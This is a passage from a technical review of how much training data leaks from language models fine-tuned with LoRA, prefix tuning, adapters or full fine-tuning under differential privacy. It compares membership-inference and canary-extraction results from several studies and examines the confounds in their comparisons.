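In their main experiments, Marek and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, last-layer training, LoRA and prefix tuning on Pythia 1B. Prefix tuning freezes the model and trains extra vectors that its layers treat as if they came before the prompt. They fine-tuned the model on SAMSum chats and summaries, German Wikipedia articles, and books, program code and Enron emails from the same collection as Pythia's pre-training data.

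Their strongest membership attack compares the model's loss on a text with that of a shadow model, which the attacker fine-tunes in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. The table gives the attack's AUC at ε = 8. The books, code and emails in the table come from a part of the collection that Pythia was not pre-trained on.

| Method | Weights trained | Chats | German articles | Books | Code | Emails |
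|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Last layer only | 100 million | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 1 million | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

No method was safest on every dataset. Training only the last layer leaked the most on chats and the least on emails. LoRA was the most consistent, and the team concludes that it generally offers the best balance of privacy and usefulness. But this advantage did not hold for every model. On Pythia 1.4B, with data similar to the pre-training data, LoRA leaked more than prefix tuning, with an average AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.68 at ε = 8. On OLMo 1B, LoRA averaged 0.98 on the chats and German articles, compared with 0.76 for last-layer training.

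The team chose training settings that gave similar validation losses to make the comparison fair. At ε = 8, the four Pythia 1B models trained on chats had losses between 2.451 and 2.462, compared with 2.747 before fine-tuning. Despite the similar losses, last-layer training produced worse summaries, which scored 26.5 on ROUGE-1, against 38.4 for LoRA and 38.8 for full fine-tuning.

On the other datasets in the table, the private models had hardly learned anything. Their losses differed from the original model's by less than 0.04, and on code and emails every method made the loss slightly worse. Prefix tuning also had a different starting point, because an untrained prefix disrupts the model. On code, adding one raised the loss from 1.539 to 2.141, and training brought it down to 1.557. The prefix therefore had to learn a lot to reach roughly the same loss as the other methods, which may have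 contributed to its high AUC on code.

The losses differed much more in some of the other comparisons. For Pythia 1.4B trained on books at ε = 8, they ranged from 3.046 with LoRA to 3.815 with full fine-tuning. Differences in leakage between those models could come as easily from how well training went as from which weights it changed.

Matching the losses also meant letting other settings vary. The search covered learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.005, 1 to 32 epochs, and batches of 4 to 64 records. Hu and colleagues found that such settings can strongly affect memorisation at a fixed ε. In the benchmark, for example, one LoRA model on German articles at ε = 8 had an AUC of 0.77 and a perplexity of 14.3, while the one in the table had an AUC of 0.59 and a perplexity of 15.4. These two models differ as much as the best and worst methods do on that dataset.

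A more serious problem is that the attack scores at ε = 0.1 look too high. A valid guarantee at that budget limits the expected AUC of an attack on the fine-tuned model to about 0.55, if members and non-members come from the same pool. Yet the shadow-model attack reached 0.80 on code after full fine-tuning, and 0.74 after last-layer training. The non-members may have been in the shadow model's training data, in which case the attack partly detected what the shadow model had seen. The privacy accounting could also be wrong. Until the cause is clear, the differences in the table are weak evidence about how well each method protects its training data.

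The methods looked much more alike when the attacker used the public pre-trained model for comparison instead of a shadow model. At ε = 8, the average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51 on the chats and German articles, and between 0.52 and 0.58 on data similar to the pre-training data. At ε = 0.1, no average exceeded 0.51.

### Extraction tests and prefix tuning

Marek and colleagues also added a random ten-token prefix to 1 per cent of the training records and ranked it against 256 alternatives. The maximum possible exposure was about 8 bits, and chance would give an average of 1.44 bits. On data similar to the pre-training data, average exposure without noise was 7.41 bits for prefix tuning, 5.98 for full fine-tuning, 3.03 for LoRA and 2.26 for last-layer training. At ε = 8, all four averages were between 1.54 and 1.63.

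In these results, prefix tuning leaks the most when training is not private, but the same paper's discussion calls it the least vulnerable to extraction. Measured leakage from full fine-tuning also rises, without explanation, from 1.56 bits at ε = 8 to 3.74 bits at ε = 0.1. A smaller budget should reduce the possible leakage if nothing else changes, so the rise may come from different training settings or an error in the test.

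Du and colleagues found the opposite ranking for prefix tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) using full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix tuning and P-tuning, which trains vectors added to the model's input. Their canary was a sentence with an eight-character code, repeated about 92 times to make up 0.25 per cent of the 36,718 Wikipedia training samples. Without noise, prefix tuning and P-tuning gave much lower exposure than full fine-tuning and LoRA, which produced the extreme values mentioned in the introduction.

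The membership results followed the same pattern. The team trained GPT-2 XL on 10,000 news articles and used 1,000 others as non-members. Without noise, the membership attack had an AUC of 0.978 after full fine-tuning, above 0.8 after LoRA, and about 0.6 after prefix tuning or P-tuning. With private training, all four methods had an AUC of about 0.58.

Du and colleagues suggest that prefix tuning and P-tuning memorise less because they leave the core layers unchanged. The methods reached similar perplexity when trained without noise, so a general failure to learn doesn't explain the difference. But prefix tuning and P-tuning also trained far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so they may leak little because of how many weights they train rather than where those weights are.

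The size of the prefix may help explain why the two studies disagree. Du's team used a prefix of 30 tokens, while Marek's used 64. Prefix tuning usually trains less than 1 per cent as many weights as the model contains, but in the benchmark by Marek's team it trained 13 per cent as many, so a method's name is a poor guide to how much it can memorise.

In Du's experiments with private training, prefix tuning had by far the worst perplexity. It did worse on GPT-2 XL than on the smaller model, while the other three methods did better on the larger one. Full fine-tuning gave the best combination of low perplexity and low measured leakage, so Du and colleagues prefer it to LoRA under a fixed privacy budget, contrary to the benchmark's recommendation.

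### Fewer trained weights

Comparisons with adapters have similar confounds. *Efficient and Private* (Ma, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Full fine-tuning trained about 67 million weights, LoRA 0.74 million and adapters 0.60 million. A simple membership attack based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.59 after full fine-tuning without noise, 0.52 after LoRA and 0.53 after adapters. Private full fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered the AUC to 0.50.

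That left no measurable leakage for freezing to reduce. On a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, LoRA and adapters even had slightly higher AUCs than full fine-tuning under private training. The methods also differed in other ways:

| Method | Learning rate with noise | Epochs | Review accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00007 | 3 | 84.9% |
| LoRA | 0.0008 | 3 | 85.9% |
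| Adapters | 0.001 | 5 | 75.6% |

The adapters learned much less about the task, which could have lowered their leakage regardless of which layers they were in. LoRA matched full fine-tuning's accuracy but used a learning rate more than ten times as high. Using the same learning rate would not have made the comparison fair either, because it has a different effect when training small added matrices.

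Several studies without differential privacy have found that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* reports this for GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, which copied almost nothing from the training data under LoRA. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found the same when three clients trained a model together. It tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and used medical, legal and financial data. Du's canary experiment is an exception, perhaps because about 92 copies were enough for the model to memorise the code completely under either method.

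The number of LoRA weights may matter less than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues raised the LoRA rank in Llama 3.2 1B from 8 to 64, which increased the number of trained weights from 5.6 million to 45.1 million. When the model always wrote its most likely continuation, it reproduced 40 pieces of personal data at both ranks, but the number of distinct items rose from 17 to 23. With 32 sampled continuations per prompt, it reproduced 849 at both ranks, and the number of distinct items rose from 165 to 199. The test used no privacy noise and spread the extra weights over the same parts of the model, so it concerns capacity and not the choice of layers.

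To test the layer split itself, researchers could put the same number of LoRA weights in either the lower or the upper half of a model, with the same ε, batch size and number of steps. They would tune the learning rate for each half, compare models that had learned the task equally well, and count the planted secrets each one reproduced. To test extra noise instead of freezing, they would train both halves and shift noise between them while keeping the joint μ constant. None of the fine-tuning comparisons here ran either test, so their differences in leakage can't be attributed to the choice of layers alone.
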